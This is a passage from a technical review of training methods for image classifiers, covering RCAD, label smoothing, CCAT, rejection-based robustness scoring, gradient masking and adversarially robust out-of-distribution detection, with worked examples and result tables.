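In training runs on the 2,000-image subset with step sizes from 0.1 to 1.2, RCAD helped only when the step size was above about 0.5. This fits the small linear example, where a short step made the classifier rely less on the real feature. CCAT, which uses smaller perturbations, also had a clean error 1.8 points higher than standard training on CIFAR-10.

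Replacing RCAD's entropy term with label smoothing on the altered images tests how much the choice of target matters. With a small step size of 0.02, label smoothing did clearly worse than RCAD on every dataset. With RCAD's usual step size of 0.5, it did about as well, and possibly better on a few datasets.

| Target for the altered image | Small step | Large step |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | Loses 1.4 to 4.0 points | No result |
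| Smoothed label | Worse than RCAD | About as good as RCAD |
| Maximum entropy | No benefit with 2,000 images | Gains 0.1 to 1.9 points |

Setlur and colleagues don't find the result with smoothed labels surprising, since they regard label smoothing as a relaxed form of entropy maximisation. But the two methods can set very different targets. Their ordinary label-smoothing runs used a smoothing strength of 0.2 on most datasets, which leaves the original label with a probability of 0.8. They don't give a separate strength for the altered images. If it was also 0.2, a target that mostly repeated the original label worked about as well as maximum uncertainty, even though the altered images supposedly no longer resembled anything in the training data.

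An example shows what the targets have in common. Suppose that a long step from the cat photo gives a prediction of 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The table shows how strongly each target pushes the three scores up or down, before any weighting:

| Target | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | +0.16 | −0.31 | +0.15 |
| Smoothed label (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | +0.60 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
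| Original label | +0.80 | −0.70 | −0.10 |

All three lower the score for "dog", the wrong class whose score the long step raised, and differ mainly in which class's score goes up instead. If lowering the wrong class's score is enough to produce the benefit, the noise-feature explanation could still be right, because an exaggerated noise feature might have raised the score for "dog". But the benefit wouldn't depend on training the model to make less confident predictions.

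The most informative test would be training with the original label at a large step, the combination missing from the earlier table. If this also raised clean accuracy, step size would matter more than the target. Setlur and colleagues' linear theory doesn't predict the result, because it covers only the entropy term.

A comparison with virtual adversarial training (VAT) also suggests that the exact target matters little. VAT discourages the prediction from changing along the most damaging direction, a target nearly opposite to RCAD's. In a semi-supervised test on CIFAR-100, both methods could use the rest of the training images without their labels. With 2,000 labels, RCAD reached 33.03% accuracy and VAT 32.74%. With 10,000, they reached 62.98% and 62.81%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target, because the two methods also move images by different distances.

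None of these experiments shows that the direction has to be adversarial. One test would be to move each image the same distance in a random direction and maximise entropy there. If accuracy rose by the same amount, the gain would come from penalising confidence far from the data in general, and the noise features in the adversarial direction would contribute little. Setlur and colleagues did not report such a test.

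### Penalties on the training images themselves

With a step size of zero, RCAD becomes an older method that penalises confidence on the training images. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, used the loss

L(x, y) − β · H(x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The entropy term discourages the model from putting all its probability on one class, which they regard as a common symptom of overfitting.

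Label smoothing has a similar purpose. Both methods penalise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's prediction p and the uniform distribution u, but the confidence penalty uses the divergence from p to u, and label smoothing uses the divergence from u to p. *Towards Understanding Label Smoothing* (2020) describes the relation in the same way.

The direction of the divergence matters most for very confident predictions. When a three-class prediction changes from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001), the divergence in the confidence penalty rises only from 0.99 to 1.10, which is almost its maximum. The divergence in label smoothing rises from 1.98 to 5.04 and has no upper limit. Label smoothing therefore keeps discouraging extreme confidence after the confidence penalty has leveled off.

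On images, the gains were small. Pereyra and colleagues trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 with dropout and without data augmentation (adding shifted, flipped or otherwise varied copies of the training images). Label smoothing lowered the test error from 7.04% to 6.89%, and the confidence penalty lowered it to 6.77%, which is 27 fewer mistakes per 10,000 images than with dropout alone. With data augmentation, neither the confidence penalty nor the other regularisation techniques they tried, including dropout, improved the results. On MNIST, the errors were 1.28% with dropout, 1.23% with label smoothing and 1.17% with the penalty, each with an uncertainty of 0.06 percentage points.

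Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020) likewise report that label smoothing and entropy maximisation can preserve clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training lowers it. Penalising confidence on unmodified images is therefore unlikely to hurt accuracy much, but it doesn't reliably improve accuracy by a large amount.

RCAD is more accurate than label smoothing when training images are scarce. Its lead is 1.3 points with 500 CIFAR-100 images and 1.6 with 1,000, but only 0.4 with 10,000. On the full dataset, label smoothing scores 77.4%, between RCAD's two published figures. Label smoothing also needs almost no extra computation, so a developer with plenty of labelled data and an ordinary network has little reason to choose RCAD over it.

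Label smoothing and RCAD can improve accuracy more together than either does alone. On full CIFAR-100, label smoothing alone adds 1.0 point to standard training and RCAD alone adds about as much, but together they add 2.7 points, reaching 79.1%. With 2,000 images, the combination reaches 32.2%, compared with 28.5% for standard training. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, adding label smoothing to RCAD brings no further improvement.

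Label smoothing may help RCAD by keeping the model less confident on the training images, which would make the input gradients larger and RCAD's steps longer. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured the step lengths.

RCAD also combines well with other ways of reducing overfitting. Setlur and colleagues added it to four base methods on each of the six datasets:

- standard data augmentation;
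- label smoothing;
- CutOut and CutMix, which blank out part of an image or replace it with part of another;
- MixUp, which blends two images and their labels.

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gains were on the smaller datasets. With 2,000 images, for example, adding RCAD to label smoothing raised accuracy by three points. The headline claim of a 1–3% improvement is for adding RCAD to existing techniques. In the main comparison with standard training, RCAD gained more than one point on only two datasets, both subsets of CIFAR-100.

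### Regression

RCAD also works for predicting numbers, where there are no classes to make equally likely. Setlur and colleagues had the model predict a normal distribution for each input, with a mean and a variance σ². Its entropy is

½ · log(2πe · σ²)

The RCAD term therefore rewards a larger predicted variance at the altered input and does not directly affect the predicted mean there. Unlike a classifier's entropy, this entropy has no maximum, so the loss could keep falling as the variance grew.

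They tested the method on five small datasets and measured the negative log-likelihood on new examples, for which lower is better:

| Dataset | Standard | ME-ADA | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.85 | 3.01 | 2.60 |
| Concrete | 3.25 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Energy | 1.85 | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Wine | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Yacht | 1.66 | 1.78 | 1.54 |

RCAD does best on four of the five datasets, although its lead over ME-ADA on Concrete is within the margin of error. On Wine, it does worse than standard training. Negative log-likelihood depends on both the predicted mean and the variance, so a model can improve its score by estimating its uncertainty more accurately, even if its predicted means are no better. Setlur and colleagues do not report the errors in the predicted means, so we can't tell from the table whether RCAD improved the predictions or only the uncertainty estimates.

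### No independent replication

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of these results or a practical use of RCAD, although the code is public. The main uncertainties, which a second group could most easily resolve, are whether the gains survive when every method gets the same amount of tuning and whether they persist with newer networks and training recipes.

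*Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), the closest independent study, tested a related idea on text by maximising the entropy of question-answering models' predictions on heavily altered inputs. Training a model to have low confidence on one kind of alteration often failed to give it low confidence on other kinds. The study used a different task and was not a replication of RCAD, so it doesn't contradict RCAD's gains on ordinary test images. But it suggests that a model can learn to have low confidence on the altered inputs used in training without learning anything more general.

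## Whether low confidence amounts to robustness

A classifier can avoid a mistake under attack by giving the right label or by declining to answer. Robust accuracy counts only the right label as a success, while CCAT's thresholded robust error counts neither as an error. RCAD has no reject option, so lower confidence helps it under attack only if the right label still has the highest probability.

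Attacked images don't naturally get low confidence. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, attacked classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Many of the wrong predictions had very low entropy, and attacks that raised the loss further usually lowered the entropy further. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared clean images with images attacked by PGD at 2/255. When one image of each kind was picked at random, the clean image had the higher confidence only 37% of the time. A confidence threshold on such a model would tend to reject clean images before attacked ones.

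Checking whether a prediction stays the same under mild changes to the input, such as a small rotation or blur, raised the 37% to 83%. An attacker can evade this check by also searching for mistakes that persist under such changes, but far fewer attacks then succeed.

Stutz and colleagues designed CCAT to give attacked images lower confidence than clean ones, so that the classifier can reject them. Even if that works, an attacker may still gain something from the rejections.

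### When a rejection counts as a failure

Suppose a self-driving car reads traffic signs and needs a person to take over whenever its classifier declines to answer. An attacker who can't make the classifier misread a "speed limit 60" sign may still be able to make it decline. If a change of one brightness level is enough, the attacker can force a handover at every sign, and the car becomes useless without anyone noticing a difference in the pictures.

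Suppose two classifiers are tested on 1,000 attacked signs, with an attack budget of eight levels. The first never declines and misreads 400 signs. The second misreads none, but a change of one level is enough to make it reject any of them. If rejecting an altered image doesn't count as an error, their error rates are 40% and 0%, and the second classifier gets a perfect score despite being useless.

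Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, fix this by giving each rejection a cost that depends on the size r of the change. Rejecting a clean image costs 1, and the cost never rises as r grows. For each image, the attacker picks whichever allowed change costs the model most:

total robust loss = average of [ max over allowed changes of (1 if the model accepts a wrong label; cost(r) if it rejects; 0 if it is right) ]

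They use two kinds of cost. The step cost is 1 for changes up to a chosen share of the budget and 0 beyond it. The ramp cost falls smoothly:

cost(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

With t = 2 and a budget of eight levels, the loss is 0.77 for rejecting a change of one level and 0.06 for rejecting a change of six levels. The second classifier's loss is now 0.77, well above the first one's 0.40. The loss for rejecting large changes stays small because a heavily altered picture may no longer have a clear right answer.

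A reject option can still help under this score. Suppose that a classifier labels every clean image correctly and that each image is at least six levels from the nearest decision boundary. Without a reject option, an attacker with a budget of eight levels can push some images across. Now suppose the classifier rejects any image within two levels of a boundary. A change of up to four levels leaves an image outside this strip, so the classifier still labels it correctly. A change of eight levels can move an image at most two levels past the boundary, where the classifier rejects it. However, the classifier also rejects some images, altered by four to six levels, that it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

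Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their bound also shows that a wider strip protects against larger attacks but leads to rejections after smaller ones.

### RCAD's only attack test

Setlur and colleagues tested RCAD against one attack, a single FGSM step. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | 2,000 images, clean | 2,000 images, attacked |
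|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 88.3 | 76.4 | 67.4 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| One-step adversarial | 93.1 | 92.9 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 27.1 | 27.2 |
| ADA | 95.2 | 88.1 | 76.5 | 72.7 | 28.7 | 27.0 |
| ME-ADA | 95.6 | 93.1 | 77.1 | 74.8 | 29.4 | 27.6 |
| RCAD | 95.7 | 93.0 | 77.3 | 74.5 | 30.4 | 28.1 |

Under attack on CIFAR-10, RCAD and adversarial training have similar accuracy (93.0% and 92.9%), but RCAD starts from a higher clean accuracy and loses 2.7 points, while adversarial training loses 0.2. The standard network loses 6.9 points, so RCAD has some resistance to this particular attack. Setlur and colleagues call the results preliminary and conclude only that RCAD "may be somewhat robust to adversarial attacks".

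The attack in the RCAD test was extremely weak. Its reported strength is 0.05 in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 colour values, that is about 0.004 of a brightness level each. If 0.05 instead meant the largest change to any one value, it would be almost 13 levels, and the standard network's 88.3% accuracy would be very hard to explain. In Hou and Liu's tests, a standard ResNet-18 kept 62.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after an FGSM step of one level and 21.11% after a step of eight. Since the standard network in the RCAD test lost so little accuracy, the attack was probably weaker than a change of one level.

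More attack steps widen the gap further. In Hou and Liu's grid, the same standard network falls to 0.14% accuracy under a multi-step attack at 4/255. A test that leaves a standard network at 88.3% therefore can't distinguish a robust model from one with no useful robustness.

The adversarially trained baseline may not be robust either. Its clean accuracy of 93.1% nearly matches what Hou and Liu got from PGD training at 1/255, and that network was only 20.50% accurate under attack at 8/255. Or the baseline may have collapsed, as can happen with one-step training. In either case its accuracy under the FGSM test would be high, so RCAD matching it is only weak evidence that RCAD is robust.

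RCAD's training also changes the model's predictions one gradient step away from each photo. A one-step test moves the photo in roughly the same direction, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient after each step and can move it in a different direction. Clean accuracy does not reveal whether a model is weak against PGD. For example, when Teymourian and colleagues raised the perturbation budget used to train a fast method called MultiGrad from 12/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy rose from 73.50% to 74.87%, but accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 36.65% to zero.

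Setlur and colleagues report no multi-step attack, no AutoAttack result and no test at a larger budget, so RCAD's robustness at 8/255 is unknown. It is probably low, because the loss rewards the original label only at the clean photo.

### How masked gradients flatter a defence

A gradient attack can fail because no harmful change exists within the budget, or because one exists but the gradient doesn't lead to it. In the second case, called gradient masking, the model is still vulnerable even though its measured robustness is high.

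Very high confidence can cause this by making the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Very low confidence can cause it too. If training pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities throughout a region, the prediction barely changes there, so an attack that tries to raise a wrong class's probability has almost no gradient to follow.

Suppose an attacker of a ten-class model can only brighten a photo, by up to eight levels. The probability of the wrong class "dog" is zero for the original photo, rises to 0.10 at two levels, stays there through six and jumps to 0.90 at seven. A gradient attack reaches 0.10 and stops because the slope is zero. The evaluator concludes that the attacker can't produce a confident mistake, although trying all eight levels would have found one.

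Real attackers can change 3,072 values, so they can't try every combination. If a random search finds a confident mistake, that proves the gradients were misleading, but finding nothing proves little. Attackers can also start from many points, optimise a different loss, or compute the attack on a similar network and transfer it.

Implausibly high accuracy at a very large perturbation budget is another warning sign. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares a small CIFAR-10 network trained by reinforcement learning with one trained by supervised learning. At the largest of seven L2 budgets, PGD with 250 steps lowers the supervised network's accuracy to 5.00% but the reinforcement-learning network's only to 55.77%. The study's main budget is an L2 length of 7.0, which is fourteen times the usual 0.5 and enough to change every colour value by 32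 levels. Addepalli and colleagues found that many pictures clearly show another class after L∞ attacks of that size. PGD probably failed to find the harmful changes, since a small network without adversarial training is unlikely to resist them. An attack that doesn't use gradients would be the natural check.

### CCAT under stronger attacks

CCAT has the same flat predictions, and the original search for attacks on it was probably incomplete. Chen and colleagues tested it again with a larger set of attacks. They scored each image by its worst result across all the attacks and counted rejected clean images as errors.

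They also tested adversarial training with a confidence threshold and their own method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). CPR starts with an adversarially trained classifier. For each image, it runs a short PGD attack on the classifier's own prediction, within about 1.4 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. If the label changes, the image lies close to a decision boundary and CPR rejects it. This is a practical version of the two-level strip in the earlier example.

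The table gives the total robust loss in percent. Under "Free", rejecting an altered image never counts as an error. Under "Charged", it counts as an error if the change is at most 5% of the budget.

| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training, free | Adversarial training, charged | CCAT, free | CCAT, charged | CPR, free | CPR, charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 16.8 | 92.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
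| MNIST, 0.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.5 | 99.4 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 100.0 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 72.3 | 100.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 |

The biggest reversal is on SVHN, where the original case for CCAT was strongest. At twice the perturbation budget used in training, Stutz and colleagues measured an error of 53.1% for CCAT and 88.4% for half-clean adversarial training. Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 94.5% for CCAT and 88.2% for adversarial training. The two studies use slightly different budgets, thresholds and scores, but these differences are too small to explain CCAT's 41-point rise. Chen and colleagues attribute CCAT's poor results to their stronger attacks.

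CCAT keeps one advantage under these attacks. On MNIST with perturbations of 0.4, its loss is 24.5%, while adversarial training fails on every image. But this advantage depends on not penalizing rejections, and an attacker can make CCAT reject 99.3% of the MNIST test images with a change of 0.02 or less, about five brightness levels.

CCAT's high charged losses follow from its design, because the target confidence falls steeply even for tiny changes. On CIFAR-10, the target is already far below a typical threshold at one full level, the smallest change an image file can store. The problem therefore arises with real image files, although one could call it unfair to count changes of 5% of the budget against CCAT, since they are only 0.4 of a level.

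CPR's loss hardly changes when rejecting a slightly perturbed image counts as an error, which shows that a model can reject some attacks without also rejecting images that have barely changed. It still fails on 43% of CIFAR-10 images at the usual perturbation budget, and it needs about ten extra attack steps for every image it classifies.

Chen and colleagues tested only L∞ attacks, so their results don't contradict CCAT's large leads under L2, L1 and L0 attacks. However, those leads were measured with the older and weaker collection of attacks.

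### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a general reason to doubt large gains from rejection. It proves that any model that can reject attacks of size ε could be used to build a classifier that has no reject option and labels images correctly under attacks of size ε/2.

Here a model is robust on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and then, for every change up to ε, either labels the result correctly or rejects it. Suppose that a detector is robust on a cat photo up to eight levels, and that an attacker changes the photo by at most four. The new classifier works like this:

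1. It runs the detector on the picture it received. If the detector gives a label, it returns that label.
2. If the detector rejects the picture, it searches all pictures within four levels of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original photo is within four levels of the input and the detector accepts it. Any other picture the search finds first is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original. The detector is robust within that distance, so it must label any picture it accepts there "cat". The classifier is therefore right on every image on which the detector was robust. The same argument in coding theory shows that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

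The proof holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It doesn't produce a practical classifier, because nobody can search all those pictures efficiently.

A second theorem shows the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects any image that has another image within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. This is CPR's rule with a much larger radius and a perfect search. The detector may reject many clean images, and its clean accuracy can be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

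Limits on the robust accuracy of classifiers also apply to detectors, at twice the perturbation budget. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.06. A detector with 99% clean accuracy, counting rejected clean inputs as errors, therefore has the same limit at 0.12. Tramèr's paper puts the detector's limit at half the classifier's budget, but the theorem supports twice the budget, not half.

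The theorem is mainly useful for checking published claims. One detector's inventors reported 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks of length 2.9. This implies that a computationally inefficient classifier could reach 75% robust accuracy against attacks of length 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 30% at that length. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Most of these detectors' inventors had not tested them against attacks designed to avoid detection, and other researchers later broke several of them.

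The claims about detectors could still be true if unlimited computation at test time made robust classification much easier. Tramèr considers this unlikely because robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computation. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images. Results with mathematical guarantees also fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed accuracy was 39% for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

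Stronger claims about detectors become plausible as classifiers improve. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard now has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so a detector with 75% robust accuracy at 16/255 would no longer imply a breakthrough in classification.

CCAT's original L∞ results on CIFAR-10 are too modest to look suspicious by this test. Its SVHN result under L0 attacks is more surprising. An error of 3.5% when an attacker may change any ten pixels implies that a classifier exists that labels roughly 95% of images correctly whichever five pixels the attacker changes. CCAT's figure may be right, but it needs to be tested with a much stronger L0 attack before anyone relies on it.

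Detecting attacks remains difficult in recent work. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to give attacked images their original labels. The system rejects an image when this verifier assigns low probability to the classifier's answer. They then attacked both networks together. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. Under an L2 attack, a type not used in training, about 96% did.

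The verifier still beat the simpler detectors tested under the same kind of attack at 8/255. Most of its advantage came from training it on attacks aimed at both networks. So the detector works largely because it contains an adversarially trained classifier, as one would expect from Tramèr's argument.

### Ranking mistakes by uncertainty

A reject option limits the damage from an attack only if the model is less confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. Robust accuracy doesn't measure this. Suppose two models label 1,000 attacked images and each rejects the 500 labels it is least confident in. The first model gets 500 wrong but rejects all of them. The second gets only 450 wrong, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so it accepts about 225 mistakes.

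Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many adversarial training methods, using the same networks, data augmentation and attacks for each. They measured accuracy on clean, attacked and corrupted images, and how well confidence ranked correct predictions above mistakes. They scored the ranking by the area under a curve that tracks accepted mistakes as the confidence threshold changes, so lower is better. Several methods that improved robust accuracy made the ranking worse. A developer who picks the model with the highest robust accuracy may therefore get one whose remaining mistakes are harder to reject.

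Adversarially trained models tend to be less overconfident than standard ones, but this doesn't guarantee that confidence separates their mistakes from their correct answers any better. In the MNIST experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the average confidence of mistakes on FGSM images from 97.6% to 81.4%. In the CCAT paper's two-point example, standard training can label both points correctly with a confidence near 1. Adversarial training settles on a confidence of 0.7 at both points and gets one of them wrong, so no confidence threshold can separate the mistake from the correct answer.

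Sournac and colleagues' own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), has the network output an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Suppose the evidence for cat, dog and truck is 8, 1 and 0. The parameters are then 9, 2 and 1, and their total S is 12. Dividing each parameter by S gives the model's prediction of 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. Parameters of 18, 4 and 2 would give the same prediction with more evidence. With no evidence, each class has a probability of one third.

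Training has two parts:

1. On the clean photo, the loss is the negative logarithm of the true label's predicted probability, plus a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes.
2. PGD searches within the budget for the change that moves the logarithms of the parameters furthest. A second loss term then penalises the distance between the clean and attacked values.

Limiting the change in the logarithms also limits the change in the predicted probabilities. If no logarithm changes by more than ρ, then S changes by at most a factor of exp(ρ), and each predicted probability by at most a factor of exp(2ρ). An attack that moved the parameters from 9, 2 and 1 to 3, 6 and 1 would change the first two logarithms by 1.10 each and change the prediction to "dog", with a probability of 0.6. If training kept every change below 0.2, the probability of "cat" could not fall below 0.75 × exp(−0.4) = 0.503,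 which is more than half, so the label could not change.

On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, EV-AT had a better combination of accuracy and ranking than the earlier methods, averaged over clean images and images attacked with AutoAttack. Sournac and colleagues ran each method with four kinds of data augmentation, so the advantage is less likely to depend on one favourable setting.

The method resembles TRADES more than CCAT. Its second term rewards agreement between the clean and attacked predictions and doesn't directly lower confidence under attack so, like TRADES, it can preserve a confident mistake. The rejection rule uses only the entropy of the predicted probabilities, so it treats parameters of 9, 2 and 1 exactly like 18, 4 and 2. The total amount of evidence can affect what the network learns, but it doesn't directly affect which images are rejected at test time.

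## Behaviour on corrupted, unfamiliar and distant inputs

Most unusual pictures given to a classifier don't come from an attacker. A cheap camera may add noise to a photo of a cat, and the right answer is still "cat". A photo of a fire hydrant has no right answer if the only labels are cat, dog and truck, so the classifier shouldn't be confident in any of them. A classifier that has learned to recognise trucks partly by the road beneath them may mislabel a truck parked on a lawn. A training method can help with one of these problems and make another worse.

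### Why confidence grows far from the data

Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that if almost any input to such a network is multiplied by a factor t, the network's confidence approaches 1 as t grows and the input moves far from the training data.

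A network with one input value x and two classes is enough to show the reason:

- cat score = 2 · max(0, x)
- dog score = 3 · max(0, x − 1)

Suppose the cats in the training data have x between 0.5 and 2, and the dogs between 4 and 5. Above x = 1, the dog score minus the cat score is 3(x − 1) − 2x = x − 3, so the probability of "dog" is 0.73 at x = 4, 0.88 at x = 5 and 0.999 at x = 10. The network is more confident at x = 10, far from all the training data, than on any training example.

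Larger networks behave in the same way. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. As t grows, the input eventually enters a region and stays there. The scores then change linearly with t, the score with the largest slope rises further above the others, and softmax gives its class a probability close to 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same weights in any region. The example violates this assumption when x is negative, where both scores are zero and the probability stays at one half.

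The result holds for any training method, so adversarial training, RCAD and CCAT can't keep a ReLU classifier's confidence low at every distance. The theorem matters less for real images, because colour values stop at 255, which limits how far an image can be scaled. A developer can still try to lower confidence throughout the range of possible images.

### ACET and RATIO

Hein and his co-authors proposed a remedy called ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training). It keeps the usual loss on the training photos, but also generates noise images, searches near each one for the point where the model is most confident, and trains the model to be less confident there.

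Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, replaced the noise with 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs, which makes the task much harder. Their version minimises

L(x, y) + λ · max over ‖u′ − u‖₂ ≤ ε of L(u′, uniform)

where u is a picture from the other collection and L(u′, uniform) is the cross-entropy against equal probabilities for all classes. Without the search for the worst u′, this is an older method called outlier exposure.

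ACET and RCAD both train the model to be unsure on inputs away from the training images, but they choose those inputs differently. RCAD starts from a training image and takes one long step. ACET starts from an image that need not belong to any of the classes and searches nearby images for the model's most confident mistake.

RATIO (robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution) is Augustin and colleagues' own method. It replaces the clean loss in ACET with adversarial training:

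max over ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε₁ of L(x′, y) + λ · max over ‖u′ − u‖₂ ≤ ε₂ of L(u′, uniform)

The model learns to predict the original label near the training images and to give every class equal probability near other images. On CIFAR-10, ε₁ was 0.25 or 0.5 and ε₂ was 1.

### Detecting unknown classes

Augustin and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence separates CIFAR-10 photos from six kinds of unfamiliar picture: house numbers, CIFAR-100 photos, ImageNet photos without the CIFAR-10 classes, classrooms, smoothed noise and uniform noise. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 photo gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar picture. 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing. In the last column, an attacker could change each unfamiliar picture by up to 1 in L2 norm to raise the model's confidence. The numbers after the method names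 are the L2 limits on changes to training photos.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 | AUC, no attack | AUC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial, 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |
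| RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 83.6 |

Without an attack, models with standard training detect unfamiliar images better than adversarially trained models do. An older adversarially trained model scored 81.8 on average and 46.1 on uniform noise, and the latter score means it was more confident about noise than about real photos more often than not. Under attack, standard training and outlier exposure fail almost completely, while ACET and RATIO keep most of their performance.

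ACET's robust accuracy of 52.3% under AutoAttack is the most surprising figure, because ACET never attacks the CIFAR-10 photos during training. So training a model to be unsure near other pictures can also make its labels more stable near the training photos. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to the search stopping irrelevant features from changing the model's confidence. But the effect is limited. ACET's robust accuracy was 12.7% on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks at 8/255, and 28.8% on SVHN with an L2 budget of 0.5.

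RATIO with the smaller budget matches the robustness of adversarial training at 0.5 and has 2.7 points more clean accuracy. Part of this advantage may come from the extra images, since each RATIO batch contains 128 of them in addition to the 128 training images. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the larger number of images reduces overfitting. The comparison with ACET isn't quite even either, because ACET training failed on the ResNet-50 that the other methods used, so Augustin and colleagues used a smaller ResNet-18 for it.

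Averages over the six kinds of picture can hide a lot. On CIFAR-100, RATIO raises the attacked AUC from 29.9 to 54.5, but the gain is very uneven:

| Unfamiliar pictures, attacked | Adversarial, 0.5 | RATIO, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| ImageNet photos | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| House numbers | 30.2 | 42.6 |
| Classrooms | 30.0 | 59.2 |
| Smoothed noise | 32.6 | 67.5 |
| Uniform noise | 27.9 | 97.5 |

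RATIO helps most with noise and hardly at all with photos of other everyday objects, which are the inputs a user is most likely to confuse with the known classes. Even without an attack, its AUC for telling CIFAR-100 photos from CIFAR-10 photos is 73.2, compared with 81.1 for standard training.

Lowering a model's confidence on unfamiliar pictures also lowers it on ordinary ones. Before any correction, RATIO's confidence on CIFAR-10 validation photos differed from its accuracy by 26 points on average, compared with 5 for standard training. Augustin and colleagues removed most of this gap by dividing the scores by 0.43, which raises confidence without changing any label.

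### Later detectors

An attacker can alter an unfamiliar image, such as a picture of a fire hydrant, so that the detector accepts it as a known class, or alter a familiar one, such as a traffic sign, so that the detector rejects it as unfamiliar. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) point out in *HALO* that ACET trains only against the first attack. RATIO and ALOE train against both with the same objective, but RATIO uses L2 budgets and ALOE uses L∞ budgets.

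HALO (helper-based adversarial out-of-distribution detection) is based on the structure of TRADES. It trains on unmodified images and separately discourages changes in the predictions under attack, for images from known classes and for unfamiliar images. It also adds a "helper" example, an idea from an earlier classification method. If an attack adds δ to an image, the helper is the image plus 2δ, and its label is the one a standard network predicts for the image plus δ.

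Suppose that δ makes the standard network change its answer from "cat" to "dog". HALO then trains the model to answer "dog" at twice the distance. For a perturbation that large, adversarial training would keep the label "cat", and RCAD would train the model to give every class equal probability. HALO's target is meant to stop the region labelled "cat" from extending much further than the budget requires. A person might still see a cat at that point, so the new label may be wrong.

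Without an attack, HALO's average AUC on the OpenOOD benchmark datasets was 3.15 points higher than the next best method's. Its lead was 8.99 points when attacks changed pictures of known classes, 6.79 when they changed unfamiliar pictures and 5.44 when they changed both.

*RODEO* (2025) generates unfamiliar training pictures and adapts them to the training data. In its main CIFAR-10 test, the AUC was 87.4 without an attack and 70.2 under a 1,000-step PGD attack. On MVTec, a set of industrial inspection photos, the figures were 61.5 and 14.9.

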